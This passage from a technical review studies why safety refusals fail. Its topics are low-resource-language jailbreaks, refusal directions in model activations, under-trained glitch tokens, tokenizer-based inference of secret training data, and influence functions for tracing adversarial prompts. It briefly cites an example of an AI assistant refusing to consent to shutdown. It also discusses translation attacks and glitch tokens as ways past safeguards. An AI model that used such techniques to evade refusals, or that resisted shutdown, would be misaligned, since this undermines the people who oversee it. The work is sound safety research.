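A later experiment further supports the safety-data explanation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on safety data in different mixtures of European languages. Attacks succeeded least often overall when the data covered the languages evenly. Data in only the high-resource languages also worked well, with success rates below 5% in every language except Latvian for the smaller model and above 10% only in Slovenian for the larger one. With English data alone, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in the low-resource languages.

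The two studies may be compatible. Latvian and Slovenian have far more text online than Hausa or Kamba, so the Llama models may have learned them well enough for safety training to work. If so, the shortage of pretraining text matters more until a model has learned a language reasonably well, and after that the amount of safety data matters most. No experiment has located this threshold.

### A signal of harm that doesn't lead to refusal

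A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but that representation doesn't lead to a refusal. To find out which, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked inside three models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The low-resource rate ranged from 28.8% for Qwen to 70.3% for Gemma.

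To find a signal of harm, Aziz and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in ten high-resource languages. They subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction in each model's activity. A new request's position along this direction is its harm score. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests in these languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the models use it when they refuse.

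The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In most of the languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But scores were lower overall, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the model normally refuses. Artificially strengthening the signal restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger boost and some requests still got through.

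Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to adjust the threshold, and strengthened or removed the signal accordingly. This raised the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, without changing the model's weights. The model evidently already had the pretrained knowledge needed for many refusals. This best fits the safety-data explanation, although scarce pretraining text may explain the lower scores.

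The study does not rule out poor comprehension as a partial cause. The models rarely refused harmless requests in low-resource languages, which Aziz and colleagues take as a sign that the failure is specific to harmful requests. But a model that misunderstood a harmless request could give a confused response without refusing. A model can also detect that a request is about something dangerous, perhaps from a few familiar words, without understanding it well enough to answer.

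A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, reviewed in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), found that a refusal direction taken from English also works in other languages, but that harmful and harmless requests are often poorly separated outside English. According to the review, the mismatch was strongest in Yoruba, and it is unclear whether other low-resource languages behave the same way. Aziz and colleagues tested Yoruba and five other low-resource languages, and found weak separation in some combinations of model and language but not in most.

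### The language gap in 2025 and 2026

In the leading companies' models, the gap on the original test has almost disappeared. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 responses in ten languages. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, unsafe rates in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by no more than one percentage point. Marx and Dunaiski also found that translation alone had become mostly ineffective, even against somewhat older models. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of single requests, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

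MultiJail, the test behind these results, has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its requests or similar ones. Its low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are all widely spoken, so progress in them may not extend to smaller languages.

Elsewhere the gap is still large. *LSR* (2026) found refusal rates of 35% to 55% in four West African languages, compared with about 90% in English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the gap as most serious for models built around lower-resource languages, such as Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India. The Somali results show that a low refusal rate does not by itself mean the remaining answers were harmful.

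The improvement in frontier models shows that weak refusals aren't inevitable in languages that make up a small share of the web. The companies may have added pretraining text, safety examples or both, and larger models may also transfer more of what they learn in English to other languages. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell which of these explains the improvement.

Open models could provide the missing test if a researcher pretrained several with different amounts of text in one language, gave them identical safety training, and compared both their harmful and their confused answers. Among the models tested so far, ALMA comes closest to this, but its extra text covered several languages at once.

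Choosing which text to remove would be difficult, because models also learn from related languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found similar attack success rates in Polish and Czech, and in Portuguese and Spanish, whichever languages supplied the safety data. In Marx and Dunaiski's longer conversations, the average success rate was 69% in Afrikaans and 62% in Kiswahili, although each makes up about 0.0095% of Common Crawl. The Afrikaans rate was close to the English rate of 73%, perhaps because Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch. A model pretrained without Afrikaans might still understand a request in it, so removing only the Afrikaans text could understate how much the pretraining data matter.

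## Tokens the model barely saw, and what they reveal about secret data

Some tokens in optimized prompts appear in few or no pretraining documents. These under-trained tokens are in the vocabulary because they appeared in a separate sample of text that developers used to build the tokenizer. Searching the pretraining corpus can't explain what such a token does in an attack. But the vocabulary as a whole holds information about that sample, so it is one of the few clues outsiders have to the data behind closed models.

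### From the tokenizer's sample to the training data

Developers may filter the model's training data more strictly than the sample used to build the tokenizer, or train the model on a different corpus. A string can then be missing from the training data while its token stays in the vocabulary.

The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, one of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that this token and others like it made both models behave erratically. When a user asked the model to repeat the string, it might produce a different word, evade the request or insult the user. ChatGPT behaved similarly until about February 14, 2023, when OpenAI appears to have fixed the problem.

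Readers commenting on the post traced the name to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a prolific member. Another token, " davidjl", probably comes from davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there, according to the technology blogger Willison in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. GPT-4 read that token as "jndl" or "JDL". The readers suggested that the tokenizer's sample contained the forum's comments or a copy of its leaderboard, and that OpenAI later filtered such text out of the training data. Their explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the sample.

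Researchers who can't see a model's training data can check a substitute. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the pseudonymous blogger Lao Mein (2024) searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

| Token | Position in the vocabulary | Count in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| GoldMagikarp | 42,202 | 0 |
| SolidGoldMagikarp | 43,453 | 0 |
| TheNitrome | 42,089 | 0 |
| TheNitromeFan | 42,090 | 0 |
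| petertodd | 37,444 | 29 |
| practition | 17,629 | 13 |
| practitioner | 32,110 | 9,942 |
| behavior | 4,069 | 20,609 |

These are probably counts of the data files that contain each token, not of its occurrences, because a word as common as "behavior" should occur far more than 20,609 times in a corpus large enough to train GPT-2. In either case, a count of zero means the token is absent from the corpus.

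"Practition" became rare for a different reason. Like "safeguar", it is left over from building a longer token, "practitioner". The 13 remaining cases were mostly misspellings, such as "practitioneer", and words broken across lines. Positions in the vocabulary can reveal such leftovers without a corpus. "TheNitrome" is next to "TheNitromeFan", another Reddit username, which suggests that the shorter string hardly ever occurred without "Fan" after it.

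*Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a short post on the same kind of counts, suggests that tokens start to cause odd behavior when their count is about 15 or lower. This threshold can't be exact, since " petertodd" has a count of 29 and was one of the strangest tokens in GPT-3.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers look for under-trained tokens in the model's weights. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins describe noticing the odd tokens because their embeddings were closest to the average embedding. Some readers suspected the pattern was specific to GPT-2, which uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them, whereas many later models use separate ones.

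*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method that handles both designs. The method first sets aside tokens that a prompt can't test, such as fragments of a single character and tokens the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text.

They then ranked the rest. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, a token's input embedding receives no gradient from text that doesn't contain the token. Only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each training step, changes it. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore shrinks toward zero, or stays near its small starting value if the developers don't apply weight decay to it. A small norm (the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared entries) is a sign that the model may have rarely or never seen the token.

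When the two embeddings are the same, length is less useful, because every training step also adjusts the scores of tokens that were not the right prediction. Tokens that are never right all receive similar adjustments and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo estimated this direction by averaging the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u. They then computed the cosine distance of each token's embedding e_i from it:

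d_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

A distance of zero means that the token points in exactly the same direction as the unused ones.

Finally, they tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

To validate the ranking, the researchers used OLMo v1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2 whose training data is public. The embedding measures tracked how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When the researchers ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, the top 2% of the ranking contained more than nine in ten of the under-trained tokens.

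Later detectors rely less on embeddings. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), one searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, and another looks for disturbed attention patterns.

### Matched and mismatched tokenizers

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested. These tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, but the number depended heavily on where the tokenizer came from.

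| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the Pile, like the model | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's, model also trained on the Pile | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, model trained on other data | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, model trained on other data | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
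| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Pythia and OLMo are the best models to compare because they are about the same size and use nearly the same vocabulary. OLMo has more than twelve times as many under-trained tokens, and the most obvious reason is that its training data differ from the text used to build the tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

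Factors other than a mismatch also affect how many tokens are under-trained. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the 2B model and 800 in the 7B. Even a perfect match leaves some tokens with little training. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two small models whose tokenizers came from the same corpus and differed only in the last 10% of the vocabulary. Ordinary byte-pair encoding left far more under-trained tokens there than a design that used multi-word expressions instead.

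The developers of StarCoder2, a code model, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to single documents. They traced several long tokens to a Java file that demonstrates very long variable names, others to a document full of Base64 text, and a group of Swiss German words to a source file listing solutions to a word game. These documents explain why the tokens exist, but they explain little about how the model responds to them, because the model rarely saw those tokens in training.

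Each vocabulary has its own under-trained tokens, so they can also reveal which model a closed model was built from. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's closed "medium" model failed to repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fits a leak suggesting that it derives from Llama 2 70B. Claude 2.1 failed on some leftover fragments from its published tokenizer, while the Claude 3 models, which use a different tokenizer, handled them.

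### Estimating a closed corpus from the order of the vocabulary

Companies that keep their training data secret often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate costs. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent pairs first, so the order of the merges roughly ranks pairs by their frequency in the tokenizer's training sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge is a semicolon followed by a line break. That pair is common in code and rare in prose, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

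Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this reasoning into numerical estimates. Suppose the sample contains only English and code, and that "th" occurs 30 times per 10,000 characters of English and 5 times per 10,000 of code. The semicolon pair occurs 2 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair before "th", the share of code, a, must satisfy

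40a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 5a + 30(1 − a)

which means that code makes up at least 44% of the sample. Other merges set upper limits, and thousands of them together leave little room for error. The general condition is

Σ_i α_i c_i(m_t) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p)

for every step t and every competing pair p. Here α_i is the unknown share of category i, m_t is the pair merged at step t, and c_i counts how often a pair occurs in example text from category i after the earlier merges. The example text never matches the real sample exactly, so some conditions conflict. The method therefore chooses the shares that violate the conditions least.

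Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages, and about 1.4 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because those kinds have such similar vocabularies. The method also needs suitable example text. When they used Wikipedia articles to analyze tokenizers built from web pages in ten languages, the typical error grew to 1.7 points.

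The estimates for GPT-3.5, whose tokenizer GPT-4 also used, were 63% code and 3% non-English text. The estimate for GPT-4o was 39% non-English text, with 68 languages that each make up at least 0.1% of the sample.

These figures describe the tokenizer's sample, which may differ greatly from the model's pretraining data. The first Llama's developers reported that its training data was 4.5% books and 82% web crawls, but the estimates from its tokenizer were 23.1% books and 11.3% web text. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. Developers also sometimes reuse parts of another company's tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's data, not Meta's.

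### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The order of a vocabulary can also suggest how common a phrase was. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which is shared by later OpenAI models up to GPT-5. Native speakers labeled 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted. Online gambling accounted for 459 and sexual content for 219, and the rest came from unofficial game servers, video sites and odd stock phrases. GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens of this kind.

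A fine-tuned model labeled the tokens for most other companies' models and found far fewer in this category. It flagged 48 in recent Qwen models, or 1%, and 17 in DeepSeek-V3. But the category is broad, and the DeepSeek list includes tokens that mean "play game" and "sex life", which are hardly evidence of spam. The GPT-4o list is more convincing because many of its tokens are names of particular gambling and pornography sites.

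Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's models to explain and repeat the polluted tokens, with ordinary Chinese tokens as a control. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the explanations.

| Model | Explained, ordinary | Explained, polluted | Repeated, ordinary | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |
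| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older tokenizer, which splits the same phrases into smaller, more familiar pieces. It repeated all of them correctly, so the newer models' trouble repeating them probably comes from the tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at explaining the phrases also fell, by 14 points, presumably because some of them are obscure slang. Their obscurity could account for part of GPT-4o's 44-point drop.

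The models often answered one spam token with another, as if they had learned that the two were related. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that the tokens were common in pretraining but missing from later training. As a brief check, they ran GPT-4o's tokenizer on a Chinese news page from mC4, a public multilingual web corpus. The article was normal, but spam filled the beginning and end of the page, and the name of one gambling game occurred 67 times. A single page can show how spam tokens come to be associated with each other, but not that OpenAI trained on pages like it.

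To estimate the amount of spam, Zhang and colleagues built tokenizers from open corpora and related each token's frequency F to its position i in the vocabulary. The relationship roughly follows a power law,

F(i) = e^a × i^b

where a and b come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms. They tested the fitted curve on mC4. It put the polluted share of the Chinese text at 3.13%, and the true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was about half as large again as it should have been.

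The researchers applied the curve to one GPT-4o token, the name of a Japanese adult-film performer, at position 185,946. The curve implied that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages that contain it, and estimated that such pages make up 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Working backward, this result implies that the name is about 0.017% of the text on those pages. To test the estimate, the researchers mixed pages of this kind into the Pile at 0.5% and built a new tokenizer. The name landed at position 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o, and its position changed clearly when they used clearly different proportions.

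The test is weaker than it looks because the 0.5% is supposed to be a share of the Chinese data. The Pile is almost entirely English, so the experiment matched a share of the whole corpus. The same paper reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", but the two tokens' positions differ by only 1.4%, so the curve gives them nearly equal frequencies. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

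Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the estimate without OpenAI's data. Like the Llama figures, the estimate is also limited to the tokenizer's sample. If OpenAI removed the spam before pretraining, the model may have seen very little of it, which would explain the poor comprehension just as well.

### Evidence from the gpt-oss weights

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, made it possible to tell these explanations apart. In September 2025, Lennart Finke measured the norms of the token embeddings in gpt-oss, which uses essentially the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5. About 936 tokens had very small norms, around 2. They were mainly reserved tokens and bytes that valid text never contains, so the model had probably never seen them in training.

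The Chinese spam tokens were not in this group. Many had norms above 195, among the highest of all tokens outside the basic English character set. English tokens such as " accordingly" and " code" had the highest norms overall, up to 247. If the spam tokens had never occurred in training, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings too.

Finke next asked three versions of GPT-5 and the two gpt-oss models to translate the highest-norm Chinese tokens and name their language. He asked each model about each token four times. Of the 49 tokens in his results, the full GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

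A model receives each token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, so a correct translation suggests that the token occurred in training. Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained these models on phrases from adult websites. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that a token was absent, because the token may have occurred too rarely for the model to learn its meaning.

To look for a source, Finke searched GitHub for each phrase and compared the number of hits with the number of correct answers. The two had a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With about 50 tokens, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.65. Some hits were spam repositories, and others were lists of phrases for content filters to block. Finke cautioned that the correlation does not prove GitHub was the source, because phrases with many hits there may be more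 common across the internet. Comparing GitHub hits with hits in a general web crawl would be a better test.

Readers also questioned the use of norms. One pointed out that many factors affect an embedding's length, so an experiment that changes the model would be more conclusive than a measurement. The argument about weight decay also assumes that OpenAI applied it to the embeddings in the usual way and kept the input and output embeddings separate. In Land and Bartolo's results, the embeddings of unused tokens did not shrink to zero in models that handled weight decay differently. Pythia's developers applied it only to embeddings in use, and an early version of OLMo did not apply it to embeddings at all.

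The high norms remain unexplained. Finke suggested that reinforcement learning on code came last in training and that other embeddings shrank slightly during it, but this would explain " code" better than the names of gambling sites. The model may also have seen these tokens very often. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of ethically concerning words in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and took their strong influence on those weights as a sign that the words were too common in training. A vocabulary's junk tokens may therefore include some that the model saw too often as well as some that it barely saw.

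### Garbled output and weakened refusals

Ample evidence shows that under-trained tokens garble a model's output. GPT-4o's accuracy on the Chinese spam tokens was about half its accuracy on ordinary ones. Land and Bartolo reported that OpenAI's earlier models failed to repeat many under-trained tokens, and sometimes failed to distinguish the original string from their own incorrect version or fell into repetition. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, reported that DeepSeek's models misread the token " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression. The problem remains current, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

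There is much less evidence on refusals. Geiping and colleagues found such tokens in their optimized attacks, but a gradient-guided search may pick them for reasons unrelated to refusal. Land and Bartolo cite that work when they warn that attackers could use under-trained tokens to get around a model's safeguards, but they did not test this. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* includes "policy-violating outputs" in its definition of these tokens but does not test this either.

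The insults that Rumbelow and Watkins received come closest to a safety failure, but they were responses to a harmless request, from models that are now very old. Finke noted that GPT-5 did not refuse to explain a token about explicit videos, but a model doesn't need to refuse to explain a phrase. None of these studies compared how often models refuse harmful requests with and without under-trained tokens.

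Garbling could help or hurt an attacker. Replacing an important word in a request with a weak token may make the request unintelligible to the model. Adding the token to a plainly worded request keeps the request readable and might still interfere with the steps that lead to a refusal, as might adding any other odd string.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing models that share a tokenizer. Some tokens are under-trained in OLMo but well trained in Pythia. Researchers could give both models the same safety training, add these tokens to the same harmful requests, and count nonsense answers separately from harmful ones. If only OLMo refused less often, the likely cause would be too little training on the tokens. If both models refused less often, the likely cause would be the strings themselves.

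Tracing a token depends on which stage of training it was missing from. A token absent from all training has no source in the pretraining corpus, so any effect on refusals would come from the tokenizer. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the Chinese spam tokens appeared in pretraining but not in safety training. That would be a small-scale case of mismatched generalization, with spam pages as the source. But mismatched generalization requires a model to understand the text that its safety training missed, and GPT-4o could not explain more than half of these tokens.

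## Attributing a response to training documents

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a given behavior. It can identify documents that a string search would miss because they share no text with the prompt or the response. Its main tool is the influence function, a method from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training.

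In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short runs of tokens with the conversation but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the most influential passages shared few tokens with the conversation. One came from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. OLMoTrace, which needs word-for-word matches, would probably have missed both.

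If a code-like adversarial prompt works because the model has learned to carry out whatever follows a command, the training documents responsible may contain none of the prompt's tokens.

### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Here L(z_i, θ) is the loss on document z_i. Suppose one document z gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum, θ(ε), the slope is zero in every direction:

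∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. The document's gradient gives the direction in which it pulls the weights. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

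A change in billions of weights is hard to interpret, so the researcher chooses a number f(θ) that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a response. By the chain rule,

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each document has a weight of 1/N, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N. The document's influence score is therefore df/dε divided by N, which estimates how much f would fall if the document were removed.

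### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and fits the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 1. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H is 1. The gradient for the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3, so dθ/dε is 3. Removing the 4 means setting ε to −1/4, so the influence function predicts a change of −0.75. Refitting the model to the three 0s gives θ = 0, so the true change is −1.

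The exact solution for any ε is θ(ε) = 1 + 3ε/(1 + ε), but the influence function drops the denominator and estimates the change as 3ε. The denominator matters because removing the 4 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which makes the fit easier to move. If we removed one number among 1,000, the error would be only 0.1%. But with 750 zeros and 250 fours, removing all the fours again gives an estimated change of −0.75 and a true change of −1. The error depends on the share of the data removed, so it matters when the suspected source is a large slice of the corpus.

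The example is still a favorable case because it has one minimum and the fit reaches it. A language model has many equally good solutions, and training stops before reaching any of them, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI, where G approximates H but never has negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number called the damping.

With this replacement, the formula estimates how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit a document better, with penalties for changing its other predictions or moving its weights far. This is narrower than the effect of removing the document from training. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against this quantity. They expect the method to miss larger effects, such as a document helping a new mechanism form early in training.

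### Approximating the curvature

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is an input to the layer multiplied by a gradient at its output. EK-FAC therefore approximates the layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices:

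G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A records how the inputs vary together, and S does the same for the output gradients. ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies all of S. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along each main direction of the product, which adds about 17 million numbers and corrects part of the approximation error.

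*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared EK-FAC with a slower, more accurate calculation on a model with about 1.6 million weights. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the slower method's, compared with 0.22 for a method that ignores curvature. After 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC scored 500 documents in under four seconds, while the slower method took about 15 minutes. EK-FAC is a useful approximation, but even in a tiny model it ranks many documents differently from the slower method.

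### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Scoring every document requires a gradient for each one, which takes about as much computation as another pass through the training data, so Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their corpus. One of their shortcuts was to score only documents that shared distinctive words with the query, but this has the same main limitation as string matching. It would work especially poorly for an optimized prompt that shares few words with any document.

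Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided such filters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and compared each query with all 365 million of its passages. Their method, TrackStar, first divides each entry of a passage's gradient by that entry's typical size. It then multiplies the gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. After a curvature correction, it scales the result to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of its compressed gradient with the query's.

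The compressed gradients can be stored and reused for any later query, but they take up 87 terabytes. Gradients for Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would take up over 900 terabytes at the same size per document, compared with about 42 for an infini-gram index.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts. For 51.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that stated or implied the fact. The figure for BM25, the word-matching score that OLMoTrace also uses, was 84.5%. They then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose. Many of the influential passages mentioned only one of the names involved, or made a type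 of answer more likely in general.

The extra-step test favors gradient methods because a training step itself follows a gradient. It also measures the effect of training the finished model on a passage again, rather than the passage's effect during the original training. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train it on next.

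When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages TrackStar retrieved repeated a website notice that an entry was only available in English. The notice might have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language. But Chang and colleagues also found that gradient methods tend to retrieve long, repetitive passages with little connection to the query, so a high score for boilerplate needs checking.

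### A query for refusal

For an adversarial prompt, the log-probability of the harmful response would be a poor choice of f. Many of the top documents would concern the topic of the request, because they taught the model the facts in the response. The choice between complying and refusing is a better target. Let c be a response that complies and r a refusal:

m(prompt) = log p(c | prompt) − log p(r | prompt)

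This still gives high scores to documents that make the model more compliant in general. To isolate the effect of the adversarial tokens a on a request x, the researcher subtracts the same quantity without them:

f = m(x with a) − m(x)

Suppose log p(c) is −12 and log p(r) is −1 for the plain request, so m is −11. With the adversarial tokens, the values are −3 and −5, so m is 2. The tokens shift m by 13 toward complying, and the influence scores estimate how much each document contributed to that shift. A document that supplies facts for the response should raise log p(c) both with and without the tokens, so most of its effect cancels.

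The influence formula is linear in the gradient of f, so the query's gradient is a sum of four gradients, each with a plus or minus sign. TrackStar scales gradients to length 1, so the four should be combined first, because scaling them separately would change their relative sizes.

The two responses should be ones the model actually gives, and they should be similar in length because longer responses sum gradients over more tokens. Using only the first few words of each response keeps the query close to the decision to refuse, but some responses open with a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. Using several pairs of responses makes the results depend less on any one wording. A second query should replace the adversarial tokens with an optimized string that failed as an attack. Documents that score highly on both queries probably affect how the model handles strange text in general, rather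 than making this particular attack work.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports choosing f this carefully. It uses a simple image classifier for which the effects of changing the training data can be calculated almost exactly. Replacing the loss with the model's raw score for an answer, or with one measure of the margin between answers, considerably changed the ranking of the training examples. Two attribution methods that measure different things can therefore disagree even when both are accurate.

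### Adding up scores by corpus slice

Because the formula is linear, the estimated effect of removing a slice is the sum of its documents' scores. A slice can have a large sum just because it has many documents. The table shows invented scores for a corpus with Olmo 3's proportions.

| Slice | Share of corpus | Sum of scores | Sum per 1% of corpus | Sum minus amount expected for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
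| Web pages | 76.1% | 50 | 0.66 | −10.9 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 10 | 0.74 | −0.9 |
| Code | 6.89% | 20 | 2.90 | +14.5 |
| Everything else | 3.41% | 0 | 0.00 | −2.7 |

Web pages have the largest sum, but code contributes over four times as much for its size. The last column subtracts each slice's proportional share of the total, 80, from its sum. For code, this gives 20 − 0.0689 × 80, or about 14.5, which estimates how far f would fall if an equal amount of text from the whole mix replaced the code. This resembles the comparison between DataDecide's models, where those trained without code saw more of everything else.

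Subtraction is safer than a ratio like the enrichment ratio because influence scores can be negative. At an exact minimum, the documents' gradients cancel, so the scores for the whole corpus sum to zero. In the one-parameter example, the 4 contributes 0.75 to the fit and each 0 contributes −0.25. Dividing by a total close to zero would give meaningless ratios.

The error from the one-parameter example also affects large slices. If every document in that example contributed equally to the curvature, the true effect of removing a slice with share p of the documents would be 1/(1 − p) times the estimate. The true effect would be only 7% larger than the estimate for code, but about four times the estimate for web pages. A real network could behave differently, so sums for very large slices are unreliable.

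TrackStar's scores are unsuitable for these sums because scaling every gradient to length 1 gives a one-line caption the same weight as a page of 2,000 tokens. But scaling also removes a lot of noise. In the C4 test, ranking by scores that lacked both scaling and part of the curvature correction put a supporting passage in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts. A compromise is to use scaled scores and compare each slice's share of the top 1,000 documents with its share of all documents.

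A random sample from each slice can replace a full search, but it has to be large. Grosse and colleagues found that a few documents score far higher than the rest, so one of them can determine the average of a small sample.

### The harmful-data test

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly do not. The researchers fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with ordinary instructions. The harmful examples were clearly responsible for the harmful answers that followed. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.48% of test requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone, and to about 90% after fine-tuning on a mixture.

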